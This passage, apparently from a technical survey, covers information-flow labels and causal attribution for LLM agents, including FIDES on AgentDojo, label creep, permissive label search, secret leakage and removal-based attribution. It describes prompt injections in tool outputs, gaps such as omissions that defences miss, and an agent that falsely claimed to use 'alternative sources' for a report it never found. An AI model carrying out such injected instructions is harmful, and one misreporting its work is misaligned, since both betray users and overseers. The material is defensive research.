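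The researchers accept this gap because they consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, and they note that TaintDroid and web browsers made the same compromise. *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, defined the property when many taint trackers were already in use, and observed that hardly anyone had worked out which security policy those trackers enforced. It then proved that the core rules of several popular trackers satisfy explicit secrecy. The definition describes what trackers already did, and a person with a secret might want a different guarantee.

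FIDES blocks more than explicit secrecy requires. The decision to call a tool carries the label of everything the model had read, so the policy on consequential actions stops a call that untrusted text prompted, even if none of that text appears in the arguments. But FIDES cannot stop an omission. If an email persuades the agent not to send a warning, there is no call, so no label to check. The skipped assignment in Denning and Denning's one-line program poses the same problem.

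Other systems track branches directly. *SPA* has the agent write its plan as a program before acting, and each step inside a branch or loop inherits the label of the data that controls that branch or loop. This doesn't work when the model decides what to do as it goes along, because the branching then happens inside the model, where the checker can't observe it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They hid malicious instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned, using an attack that assumes knowledge of the available tools. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either planner.

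That zero depends on how the researchers counted successful attacks. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers examined these and ruled them out, for instance because the policy had blocked the tool or permitted the action. They also did not count attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as an instruction to praise a particular place in a travel recommendation. The labels also helped, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer outside a benchmark has no such list of attacks and must decide which data to trust before they arrive.

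The cost shows up in the share of tasks completed when no one is attacking. These are averages over the four environments:

| Model and planner | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic planner | 84% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 61% | 50% |
| o1, basic planner | 84% | 44% |
| o1, FIDES | 78% | 61% |

With checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by 8 percentage points when both used GPT-4o and by 16 points when both used o1, a reasoning model. With checks off, hiding data in variables lowered task completion by 6.3 points for o1 and 23.7 points for GPT-4o, which often confused the variables' names or failed to use the separate model when it should have.

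For someone deciding whether to adopt the system, a more useful comparison is between FIDES with checks and a basic planner with no protection. Even with o1, FIDES scores 23 points lower. Both models are old, and a current one would probably handle variables better. But better models cannot close the whole gap, because the policy forbids some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is exactly what the policy is meant to prevent. Yes-or-no answers might have let the agent complete some of the other tasks, but the researchers left typed answers like these out of the runs.

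A failure in a Slack task shows the difference between accessing data and being influenced by it. The user had already named the channel, but the planner fetched the list of channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so fetching it lowered the trust of everything after it. The task did not need the list, but the labels could not represent that.

### Label creep

Label creep is the build-up of labels on data that was produced without using the labelled inputs. Joining labels can only add restrictions, so unless someone deliberately removes a label, the labels on a long-running agent grow more restrictive until they block most of what it tries to do. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, in their system, when a call fails a check on trust or permitted readers, reading more data can never make it pass.

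Splitting the work among several agents might contain the spread of labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulator with no language model. Each simulated task is a random network of tool calls, usually 20, in which some calls need the results of others. The simulator divides the calls among agents that can communicate only along certain links. Some calls introduce a "high" label. An agent that receives labelled material keeps the label permanently, even if it only passes the material on.

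The study measures lost utility as

> L = (tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all tool calls)

Suppose three agents make four tool calls. The first agent looks up a customer's sensitive records, the second makes two calls, to check the weather and the exchange rate, and the third uses the records to write a letter. If the first agent can reach the third directly, two of the four calls are high and L is 0.5. If the records have to pass through the second agent before it makes its calls, all four are high and L is 1. The weather report then carries the customer's label even though it is unrelated to the customer.

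The simulations show this effect on a larger scale. Gregory and colleagues compared nine communication layouts, including a ring, a star, a hierarchy and a full mesh. Lost utility fell as the layout became denser (rank correlation −0.96) and rose with the average number of links separating two agents (correlation up to 0.87). Adding agents also reduced the loss, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But every link has to be monitored, and a full mesh has 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20.

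Losses remained even in an ideal layout, which had direct links only where one agent needed another's result. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design can reduce label creep but cannot eliminate it, so developers also need safe ways to remove labels. The conclusion is plausible, but the simulator more or less guarantees it because it never removes labels. Nine layouts are also a small sample for a correlation, and L counts all labelled calls, whether or not a policy would block them.

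L also overstates over-labelling because it counts correct labels. In the example, the letter does depend on the customer's records. *Sightline* (2026) counts only labels from inputs that did not flow into the call. It reports a method that removes half of these labels on one agent but misses a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. Such methods are meant to keep only the labels an answer needs, but unlike the join, they don't guarantee that every real flow is labelled.

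### The refund agent with labels

To use labels for attribution, the shop can give every entry its own name as a label. The join is then a union of names. Retrieval delivers five entries, the model approves the $80 refund, and the approval receives the label

> {rule, second note, address, fraud note, refund log}

The join treats the irrelevant shipping address and the rule that permits the refund the same way, because it depends only on which items were in the call. For a single model call, the label therefore contains exactly the items in the delivery log.

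Over-labelling can also stop a legitimate refund. Suppose the shop marks the address as untrusted because the customer typed it in. Under the policy on consequential actions, the approval is then untrusted too, and the program blocks the refund. FIDES would avoid this by putting the address in a variable that the model doesn't see, so the approval would not carry the address's label. But removing the label this way doesn't show that the address made no difference to the decision. Hiding the rule would remove its label too, even though the agent needs the rule to decide.

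The join does well on two of the hard cases. It keeps both copies of the rule and the refund log on the list, however small the log's effect.

Whether the warranty note is included in the labels depends on how strictly the shop applies the method. A tracker that labels each retrieved entry separately leaves it out, because the note's text never reached the model. But step 4 of the FIDES loop gives a tool's result the labels of everything the tool may have read, which for a search tool is the whole store. Every approval would then be labelled with every entry's name, making the labels even less informative than the delivery log.

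Taint tracking can also miss an influence, as the fraud note shows. Suppose the shop moves the fraud check to a separate agent, which reads the note and writes a warning to a shared file only if the account carries a flag. The account is clean, so the agent writes nothing. The refund agent finds no warning and approves the refund. Its approval has no label from the fraud note, although a different note would have led to a refusal. Explicit secrecy permits this, so in a system that guarantees only explicit secrecy, a missing label does not rule out an entry's influence.

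### Over-labelling as the price of a guarantee

Defenders of conservative labels can reply that none of this is a fault. A label means only that an output could depend on an input, and security needs that weaker claim because an attacker will look for whatever the tracker overlooks. Labelling the address is somewhat inconvenient, but the shop could lose its money if the tracker fails to label the one entry that carried an attack.

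Recent experiments strengthen this reply by showing that text can affect an output even when it seems irrelevant to it. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for lists of random integers. An observer with a copy of the model could calculate how likely the model was to produce a given list under each possible PIN. From one list, this method picked the right condition out of five (four PINs and no PIN) 77.2% of the time, against 20% by chance. Accuracy stayed above 73% after the researchers removed lists containing the PIN or something close to it. With about 20 lists, the method recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly from 10,000 possibilities. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that routine outputs also reveal facts from a user's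 stored memories. A tracker that dropped a secret's label because the output showed no sign of the secret would have been wrong in these cases.

This defence is convincing for secrecy, but the size of the effect also matters. Small shifts in probability have many chances to change a list of random numbers, but few to change an approval, which has only two possible outcomes and usually comes out the same way. The PIN experiments justify keeping a secret's label on free text, but they are much weaker evidence that a shipping address affected a refund.

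Under this defence, a label was never meant to show that an input mattered, so an auditor cannot use it to blame one. Labels can still narrow the search, and over many steps they do this better than a delivery log for the final call. For example, they can show that a summary came from a certain email, that the agent copied the summary into a file, and that the file reached the payment three steps later. Hidden variables also let the auditor see something no delivery log records, such as that an email supplied the body of a message but the model could not see it when choosing the recipient.

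Over-labelling can weaken security as well as cause inconvenience. When labels block too much legitimate work, someone has to grant exceptions, either by relabelling data or by approving individual calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes authorizing such exceptions securely as a longstanding challenge, and Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmation requests. A shop employee who has approved fifty harmless refunds, each flagged because of a shipping address, may well approve the fifty-first without reading it. The protection then depends on the employee's attention, and the proof no longer covers it.

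## Dropping the labels of inputs the answer does not need

With fewer labels, the shop's employee would have fewer harmless refunds to approve. A program could keep an answer as it is and remove the labels that seem unnecessary, as the method in *Sightline* does, but any misjudgement then leaves a real flow unlabelled. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, replace the answer as well as the label. Their procedure has four steps:

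1. The program retrieves a set of documents C for a prompt x and runs the model on all of them, which produces an answer y.
2. It joins the labels of all the documents, then searches for less restrictive labels whose documents would make y about as likely.
3. It picks one of these labels, L′, and runs the model again on the prompt and only the documents that L′ covers. This produces a new answer, y′.
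4. It returns y′ with the label L′ and discards y.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives about 8 million. Joining the two pages' labels makes the answer untrusted. But the trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the program can answer again from that page alone and label the result trusted.

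### Searching labels instead of documents

With n documents there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, too many to try. Siddiqui and colleagues search over labels instead. For each candidate label they keep every document that is no more restricted than the label allows:

> C|L′ = all documents c in C with label(c) ⊑ L′

If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", the program has just one smaller set to test, which contains all the trusted documents.

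With more labels, the program starts at the join and moves down to the next less restrictive labels. It continues down from each label that passes the test and abandons the branch when a label fails. The search returns every passing label that has no passing label directly below it, and there can be several. One test question asks for the social security numbers and birth dates of two people. Document A holds both facts about the first person, B and C hold one fact each about the second, and D holds both facts about the second. The correct result is two labels, {A, B, C} and {A, D}, and the application chooses between them.

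Abandoning a branch is safe only if adding documents never makes the answer less likely. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that under this assumption the search finds every minimal label. Irrelevant text can make the answer less likely, so the assumption often fails and the search may miss some minimal labels.

The number of tests can't exceed the number of possible labels, but the number of possible labels grows exponentially with the number of documents if each document has its own label. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six levels of labels. Those figures fit labels that can combine freely. If six levels are ranked in a single order from public to top secret, the search needs at most five tests.

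### When a smaller set is good enough

The program does not write a new answer for each candidate set. It calculates how likely the model would have been to write the original answer, y, from that set. The measure is perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

> PP(y | x, C) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the prompt, the documents and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean that it found the answer more surprising. A label L′ passes if

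> PP(y | x, C|L′) − PP(y | x, C) ≤ λ

The tolerance λ was 0.2 in the agent experiment. If the typical token has probability 0.8 with all the documents and 0.7 with the smaller set, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.43 and the smaller set passes.

Averaging over tokens can hide a reversed decision. In a 50-token reply where every token has probability 0.9, dropping some documents might lower the probability of one word, "approved", to 0.1. Perplexity would rise only from 1.11 to 1.16, so the remaining documents would pass easily, although an agent working from them would probably refuse. If only that word were scored, perplexity would rise from 1.11 to 10 and they would fail. The definition allows other measures of quality, and one limited to the decisive words seems better for tracking decisions.

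The tolerance also needs tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues found that setting it too high or too low made the results much worse, and that news articles needed a considerably larger tolerance than simple records did.

They built the search in two ways. The more familiar one is retrieval-augmented prompting, which puts the documents in the model's prompt. The other uses a nearest-neighbour language model, in which the model predicts the next token from the user's prompt alone. A separate index stores the model's internal state at each point in the documents, along with the token that came next. The program finds the stored states closest to the current one, turns their next tokens into a second prediction, and mixes the two:

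> p(y | x, C) = γ · p_kNN(y | x, C) + (1 − γ) · p_LM(y | x)

The experiments use γ = 0.5. Dropping a document changes only the prediction from the index, which takes little compute to recalculate, so the whole search needs just one extra model call.

### Results on three datasets

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a model family from 2023. As a baseline, they asked the model itself which documents had influenced the answer.

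| Test | Model size | Search, documents in prompt | Search, nearest-neighbour model | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records: exactly the right labels | 7B | 86% | 53% | 2% |
| Personal records: exactly the right labels | 70B | 86% | 58% | 13% |
| Agent conversations: label correctly lowered | 7B | 85% | not tested | 45% |
| Agent conversations: label correctly lowered | 70B | 95% | not tested | 80% |

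The personal records are artificial. The 64 questions each came with 14 separately labeled documents, which gives 16,384 possible combinations of labels per question. The 86% figure was measured with a filter that discards labels with little average effect on perplexity. Without the filter, it was about 81%.

The second dataset contains 240 pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted, with 3,465 questions. The join was too restrictive for 647 questions. With all the relevant articles available, the search corrected the label for 57% of those questions with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. In 23% and 19% of the cases where it lowered a label, respectively, it dropped the label of an article that the reference answer needed. For both the records and the news articles, the researchers gave the search a correct answer to score instead of one the model had written, which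 made the task easier.

The agent dataset has 40 conversations in which a model looks up information on the web, in email or in a calendar. In 20 of them, the trusted results are enough. The paper's abstract reports a more permissive label than the baseline "in more than 85% of the cases", but this figure doesn't measure how often the search beat asking the model. With the smaller model, the search correctly lowered the all-inputs label in 17 of the 20 conversations, compared with 9 when asking the model. With the larger model, the counts were 19 and 16. The search also lowered the label too far once with the smaller model and twice with the larger. All the errors disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct first answer, so they came from the model's poor answers.

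Regeneration did little harm to answers whose label could be lowered. Their word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by less than 0.03. When the answer needed the untrusted document, overlap fell by more than 0.3.

Asking the model worked much better with the larger Llama, and current models are far stronger than either, so the search may have lost much of its lead in accuracy. How the program uses the model's reply matters more than that lead. If the program keeps the existing answer and attaches only the labels the model names, text in a document can persuade the model not to mention that document, and its label is lost even if it influenced the answer. If the program writes a new answer from only the named documents, the same omission can make the answer worse, but the final call doesn't include the omitted document. Zhong and colleagues use this second method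 without writing a first answer. In one version of their system, a judge model picks the parts of the history that the next step needs, and the program masks the rest before the agent's model runs. The system blocked every targeted attack on AgentDojo and lost about 2% of task utility under attack.

### What the procedure establishes

Someone who hears that the program dropped an input could take this to mean any of three things:

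- The new answer did not receive the input.
- The original answer did not depend on it.
- The choice of the smaller set did not depend on it.

The procedure guarantees that the model writes the new answer without receiving the dropped document, because the final call leaves it out. This holds even if the search made a mistake or an attacker wrote the document. The procedure still requires correct labels on the remaining documents, since one of them could be a summary of the dropped one. The prompt must not contain the dropped document's content either, and it may if an agent read the document before writing the prompt.

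The procedure drops a document's label if the remaining documents would have made the original answer almost as likely. This does not establish that the answer was independent of that document, because the model may have used it even though another document happened to contain the same facts. The tolerance also allows the procedure to drop the labels of documents that had a real but small effect.

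The choice of the smaller set usually depends on the dropped input, because the program writes the first answer from all the documents and then scores every smaller set by how well it supports that answer. The dropped documents therefore help determine which label the program chooses. Siddiqui and colleagues say that the returned answer "depends only on documents at or below" its label, which is true only once the program has fixed the label.

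### How the choice can leak a secret

Suppose a public calendar lists a meeting at three o'clock, and a user asks when the meeting is. If a secret memo repeats that time, the calendar alone supports the first answer, so the program returns "three o'clock" with a public label. If the memo moves the meeting to four, the calendar does not support the first answer, "four o'clock", so the label stays secret. A member of the public who gets no answer can infer that the memo differs from the calendar.

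Programs that change labels as they run have long had this problem. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2014) describes a public variable that a program overwrites and relabels as secret only when a secret bit is true. Anyone who can inspect the label learns the bit without reading the variable. Hiding the label does not fully solve the problem if people can see what the program blocks, because the decision to block an action can itself leak secrets (Kozyri, Desharnais and Tawbi, 2016, *Block-safe Information Flow Control*). Noninterference therefore has to cover labels as well as values, as *Value Sensitivity and Observable Abstract Values for Information Flow Control* (Bello, Hedin and Sabelfeld) points out.

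To fix this, Buiras and colleagues propose giving each label its own label, which records how secret the original label is. In the meeting example, the program chose "public" after reading the memo, so that choice is itself secret. *SPA*'s rule for branches would also put the memo's label back on the new answer, so the search would have gained nothing.

A program can avoid the leak by choosing the set without looking at the restricted documents. Siddiqui and colleagues note that when an application knows in advance which label it needs, it can skip the search and retrieve only documents that the label allows. An older technique, secure multi-execution, runs a program once for each label and gives each run only the data that readers at that label may see. Members of the public would then always hear "three o'clock". That answer would sometimes be wrong, and the program could not warn them,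 because the warning would reveal something about the memo.

The leak from a single question is small, at most one bit if the labels are just "public" and "secret". But the bits can add up over many questions, and 14 are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. When the concern is trust instead of secrecy, the dropped document may come from an attacker. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can stop the program from ever reaching a trusted label by adding distracting text.

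### Answering the refund request twice

Suppose each of the refund agent's five delivered entries has its own label and the program scores only the word that states the decision. With λ at 0.2, a smaller set of entries passes if it keeps the probability of approval above about 0.83. The search can drop the address, the fraud note and the refund log, since either copy of the rule is enough to support approval. It should return two labels, {rule} and {second note}. This shows that the rule is duplicated, which removing one entry at a time would miss.

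If the shop picks {rule}, the model approves again without seeing the second note, so even a malicious instruction hidden in that note could not have influenced the new approval. But the first approval could have relied on the rule, the second note or both, and the search could return the same two labels in each case. An auditor who wants to know why the shop paid on the first approval therefore can't find out from the second. The search also drops the refund log, which did have some influence, because its small effect on the probability of approval is well within the tolerance.

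The choice of which inputs to keep can leak information from the fraud note. Suppose the note now records a flag, so the agent's first answer is a refusal. The program can drop both copies of the rule, because the flag still justifies refusing. It can then drop the fraud note, because an agent with no rule that permits refunds may well refuse anyway. The search could end with only the shipping address. The regenerated refusal would then carry only the address's label, even though the flag caused the first refusal and, by affecting which inputs were kept, the second. Someone allowed to see the address and the rule, but not the fraud note, could learn from the agent's decision whether the account has a flag.

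## Removal tests: would the agent have acted the same without the entry?

To test whether a stored entry influenced an agent's decision, an auditor can remove the entry and check whether the agent would still have acted the same way. This is similar to the but-for test in law, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. If the agent approved a request, for example, the auditor can keep the recorded approval and calculate how likely the model would have been to produce it from the input without that entry.

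Because a model's output is random, the scored form of the test compares probabilities. For a recorded action a, a context C and an entry e,

> drop(e) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without e)

The score is positive if the entry made the action more likely and negative if it made the action less likely. A program can score the shortened context in one pass, without generating anything, by adding up the log-probabilities of the action's tokens. If removing an entry lowers the probability of approval from 0.99 to 0.20, the entry scores 1.6, and if the probability falls only to 0.97, it scores 0.02. Because logarithms measure ratios, an entry that raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 4.6, even though the agent would almost never take the action either way. Plain differences in probability are easier to read for a decision with two outcomes.

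*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) surveys ways to assign credit to the parts of an agent's run. It ranks deleting or replacing something and rerunning the agent as the strongest evidence, ahead of tracing where information went. The strength of this evidence depends on what the auditor deletes and what replaces it.

### Deleting from the prompt or from the store

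Prompt deletion removes an entry from the recorded input of one model call and keeps everything else. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests memories this way to hide harmful ones from an agent. It first freezes the set of retrieved memories, so that a new search cannot cause the change it measures.

Store deletion removes the entry from the database and reruns the whole agent, including retrieval. If retrieval returns a fixed number of entries, another entry normally replaces the deleted one, as the warranty note would if the shop deleted the address. The test then measures the effect of replacing the entry, not just removing it. Retrieving a fixed number of entries also causes a problem for learned scores. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if every run retrieves the same number of memories, the rewards from those runs cannot determine each memory's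 credit.

Prompt deletion is the right test for why the model approved this refund, and store deletion for what would happen if the shop deleted the entry. The warranty note was never in the prompt, so only store deletion can show any effect it had.

Store deletion can also remove too little. In an experiment in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record changed nothing, because the information survived in the agent's earlier answer, summary, plan and cache. An auditor who saw only that result might conclude that the record had no influence. *MemCut* (2026) starts with a more thorough deletion, removing a disclosure and everything the system derived from it. Other conversation turns can still support the same fact, and up to five of them may also have to be deleted.

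Rerunning the whole agent is also harder than rescoring one call. Liu and Li note that a text log cannot restore hidden state, undo irreversible operations or return an outside service to its earlier state. To test a refund agent without sending real refunds, the shop needs a simulated payment system and a snapshot of its data.

### Repeated runs and shared randomness

If the model's log-probabilities are available, an auditor can measure the entry's effect on a single call without sampling. Otherwise, the auditor has to run the agent many times both with and without the entry. Repetition is needed even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which 1,000 temperature-zero runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions, because the load on the server affected the arithmetic. *MemCredit*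 (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an agent was rerun at temperature zero, up to 6% of its tasks ended differently. An auditor should therefore rerun the unchanged input first and ignore any effect smaller than the variation between those runs.

In a run with several steps, a change at one step affects the later ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund because of an instruction hidden in a customer's message. The agent made the decision one step before it called the refund tool, so blaming the tool call would be a mistake. Investigators can find the responsible step by changing each candidate and rerunning the steps after it.

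Mahale shows that when one step's action is redrawn and the later steps are rerun, the result depends on the random numbers used in those later steps. In an invented four-step agent, the second step retrieves a value of 0 or 1. The fourth copies that value with probability 0.9 and otherwise inverts it. The outcome is the average of the two values, and the first and third steps have no effect. If the rerun uses fresh random numbers, redrawing the first step also redraws the retrieval, so the first and second steps get the same score in every run. Reusing the original random numbers keeps the retrieved value the same, and the first and third steps score exactly zero.

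Mahale concludes that a score of zero from one run doesn't show that a step had no influence. In one run in ten, the fourth step inverts the retrieved value. The outcome is then one half whatever the agent retrieved, so the retrieval scores zero even though the fourth step's value depended on it. Mahale recommends recording the random numbers so that a reader can tell this case from one where the step had no influence.

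### Blank or replacement text

Deleting an entry also shortens the prompt, shifts everything after it, and can change the meaning of what remains. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Replacing the entry with a placeholder of the same length keeps the positions fixed, but the model may react to the placeholder itself.

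Mahale rejects removal because it puts a system in situations it would not normally meet, and instead draws a new action from the same step. But if a step always produces the same action, the new draw is identical to the old one, and the step scores zero even if it was decisive.

A tester who replaces an entry must choose the new text, and that choice can change the result. For example, the fraud note seems irrelevant if the shop deletes it but decisive if the shop changes it to record a flag. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which assigns credit among agents working in a team, defines every score relative to the chosen intervention, so scores based on different replacements are not comparable.

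Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tried both kinds of test on simulated robots that had to return a block to the tray it came from. In the middle of a run, they replaced the robot's memory with one from a run in which the block came from a different tray. The robot then went for that other tray in all 48 continuations for each of two control systems. With one of these systems, they also cleared the memory, and the robot succeeded in only 11 of 48 runs. Clearing the memory showed that the robot needed it, and replacing it showed that the content determined where the robot went.

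### ContextCite: many random removals at once

Testing a long context one sentence at a time takes one model pass per sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to use fewer passes by removing many sentences together:

1. The program divides the context into d sources, usually sentences. A list v of ones and zeros records which sources stay in.
2. It flips a coin for each source, drops about half of them, and calculates f(v), the probability of the original response given the rest. It repeats this n times.
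3. It converts each probability to a logit, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))].
4. It fits a linear formula to the results:

> ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The logit is needed because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a linear formula can give any number. The fitting method, LASSO, minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' sizes. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of the d sources matter, the number of trials needed grows roughly as k log d. They used 32 trials for a context of 98 sentences, which takes about 32 times as much compute as the original response. The same trials are reused for every statement in that response.

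The weight wᵢ estimates how much source i raises the logit, averaged over random selections of the other sources. A weight of 2 means including the source multiplies the odds of the response by about 7.4. The weight differs from the drop in the previous formula, which removes one source while all the others are present.

On three datasets of questions and news summaries, ContextCite matched or beat single removals, attention, gradients and text similarity with just 32 trials. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in articles, and the planted text got the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one apparent miss, the planted text was meant to make a model refuse to summarize an article about a lake in New York, but the top score went to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused because of that sentence even without the attack.

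ContextCite can miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier words. Suppose a response reads, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Scoring the second sentence keeps the first one fixed, so ContextCite may not credit the source of the birth year. The same can happen with agents, which often write out their reasoning before they act. If the refund agent has already written that the rule permits the refund, the approval follows from that sentence, and removing the rule may barely change the approval's score. To avoid this, an auditor has to score the reasoning and the action together or have the model write new reasoning after each removal.

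### Attributing an agent's action

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, search an agent's whole run for what led to its last action. They divide the run into components, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory, a tool's result or a passage of the model's reasoning. The program shows the model these components one at a time, in their original order, and records how much each addition raises the probability of the action:

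> gain(i) = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

It then looks inside the components with the largest gains. For each sentence s, it adds two scores:

> drop(s) = log p(a | context) − log p(a | context without s)
>
> hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | context)

Here the context ends with the component that contains s. The drop score measures whether the action depended on the sentence, and the hold score measures how close the sentence comes to being enough by itself. The hold score helps with duplicates. Suppose that either copy of the refund rule alone gives approval a probability of 0.99, while the shipping address alone gives 0.20. All three entries have a drop score of 0, but the hold score is 0 for each copy and −1.6 for the address, so both copies rank above the address.

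Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of agents based on Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the highest-scoring sentence said the laptop had helped the user earn $800. In another run, an agent that could not find a report claimed to have used "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual supposedly based on the report. The scores pointed to the user's request, which had described the report's findings. The paper's introductory example resembles the refund log: a customer asks about a late delivery, and the agent issues a refund because its memory shows high ratings for past refunds.

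Five people also marked the sentences they thought had led to each action. The method's top sentence was among those marked by all five in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both single removal and ContextCite. With eight runs, that difference amounts to one run. The comparison also favors scores that match what people find plausible, and a plausible reason may not be what caused the action.

The gain depends on the order in which components arrive. Between the rule and the second note, whichever comes first gets the full gain of 1.6 and the other gets nothing. Credit can also go to the agent's own words instead of their source. In a run about a fitness coach, the agent's earlier reply about a knee injury had the largest gain, although the user had reported the injury in the message before it.

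### Credit that depends on the other memories

Guo and colleagues do not give a memory one fixed score. For a memory m and a set S of other memories, they define

> credit(m | S) = V(S with m) − V(S)

where V is the expected reward. If V is the probability of approval, the second note is worth nothing when S already contains the rule and a great deal when it does not.

They measured credit in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They ran the agent twice from the same saved moment, with memory m included in one run and left out of the other. The other memories and their order stayed the same. They chose these other memories at random, so that the context ranged from m alone to a full 500 tokens. Of the 1,041 comparisons, 86.9% showed no difference. Credit averaged 0.176 just after something had gone wrong and 0.029 otherwise. A memory's similarity to the current situation had almost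 no correlation with its credit (−0.011).

The 86.9% figure probably overstates how often a memory had no influence. The agent scored +1 for completing the task at that step, −1 for an invalid action or for repeating a failed one, and 0 for anything else. A memory that made it open the fridge instead of a drawer would therefore show no effect. The main statistics also come from removing one memory from the full set, which can hide a memory's influence if a duplicate remains. Each comparison ran only once, so small changes in probability would rarely show up.

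The credits were still useful for choosing memories. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to predict them and filled the agent's context with the memories that had the highest predicted credit relative to their length. The agent then completed 86.6% of new tasks, compared with 65.7% with keyword search. The predictions correlated at only 0.22 with the measured credits, so they are weak evidence about what any particular memory did.

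### Two copies of the same rule

Suppose the refund agent approves with probability 0.99 when it has one or both copies of the rule, and with probability 0.20 when it has neither. Removing either copy alone then doesn't change the probability, but removing both lowers it by 0.79.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, shares out this joint effect. It adds the entries one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes on arrival:

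> φ(e) = average over all orders of [v(entries before e, plus e) − v(entries before e)]

Here v is the probability of approval with a given set of entries. The rule contributes 0.79 in the half of all orders where it comes before the second note, and 0 in the other half. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.79 / 2 = 0.395, and the second note's is the same. The two values add up to the joint effect of 0.79.

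| Method | Rule | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one entry | 0 | 0 |
| Adding entries in order, rule first | 0.79 | 0 |
| Adding entries in order, note first | 0 | 0.79 |
| Shapley value | 0.395 | 0.395 |

Yang and colleagues prove the general result for harmful memories. If any one of r copies is enough to cause a loss of Δ, single removal gives each copy a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each a loss of Δ/r. When they planted pairs of duplicate errors, single removal found 12% of them and a method based on sampled Shapley values found 83%. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that single removal also failed in teams where every agent had an identical clone, because the clone could do the missing agent's work.

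The Shapley value has its own blind spots. With 16 copies of the rule, each would score only 0.049, just below the cutoff of 0.05 that Yang and colleagues use for harm. Someone who looked at the entries one by one could dismiss them all. The value also can't distinguish two entries that are each enough from two that are both necessary. If approval had probability 0.99 only with both entries and 0.20 otherwise, each would again score 0.395, although removing either would now lower the probability by 0.79. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculate an interaction score:

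> v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This is −0.79 when either entry is enough and +0.79 when the agent needs both.

ContextCite also gives duplicates some credit, because it chooses removals by coin flip and so removes both copies in a quarter of the trials. With enough trials and no penalty, each copy would get a weight of about 3.0. But the fitted formula would predict a 53% chance of approval with both copies removed, instead of the true 20%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such errors when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest testing the formula on a few removals not used to fit it.

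### Actual causation

A Shapley value of 0.395 is an average over hypothetical contexts, so it does not identify what caused this approval. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causation for single events. It represents an event as a set of variables linked by equations. In the early version, an entry can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some permitted change to the other variables. If the second note is removed, approval depends on the rule, so the rule is a cause. The note is a cause by the same reasoning. In Halpern's 2015 revision, the analyst can hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, the rule and the note together are the cause, and each is part of it.

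Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the entry. Each copy of the rule needs one such change, so its responsibility is 1/2. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on auditing harmful outcomes in multi-agent systems, cites both the revision and this measure.

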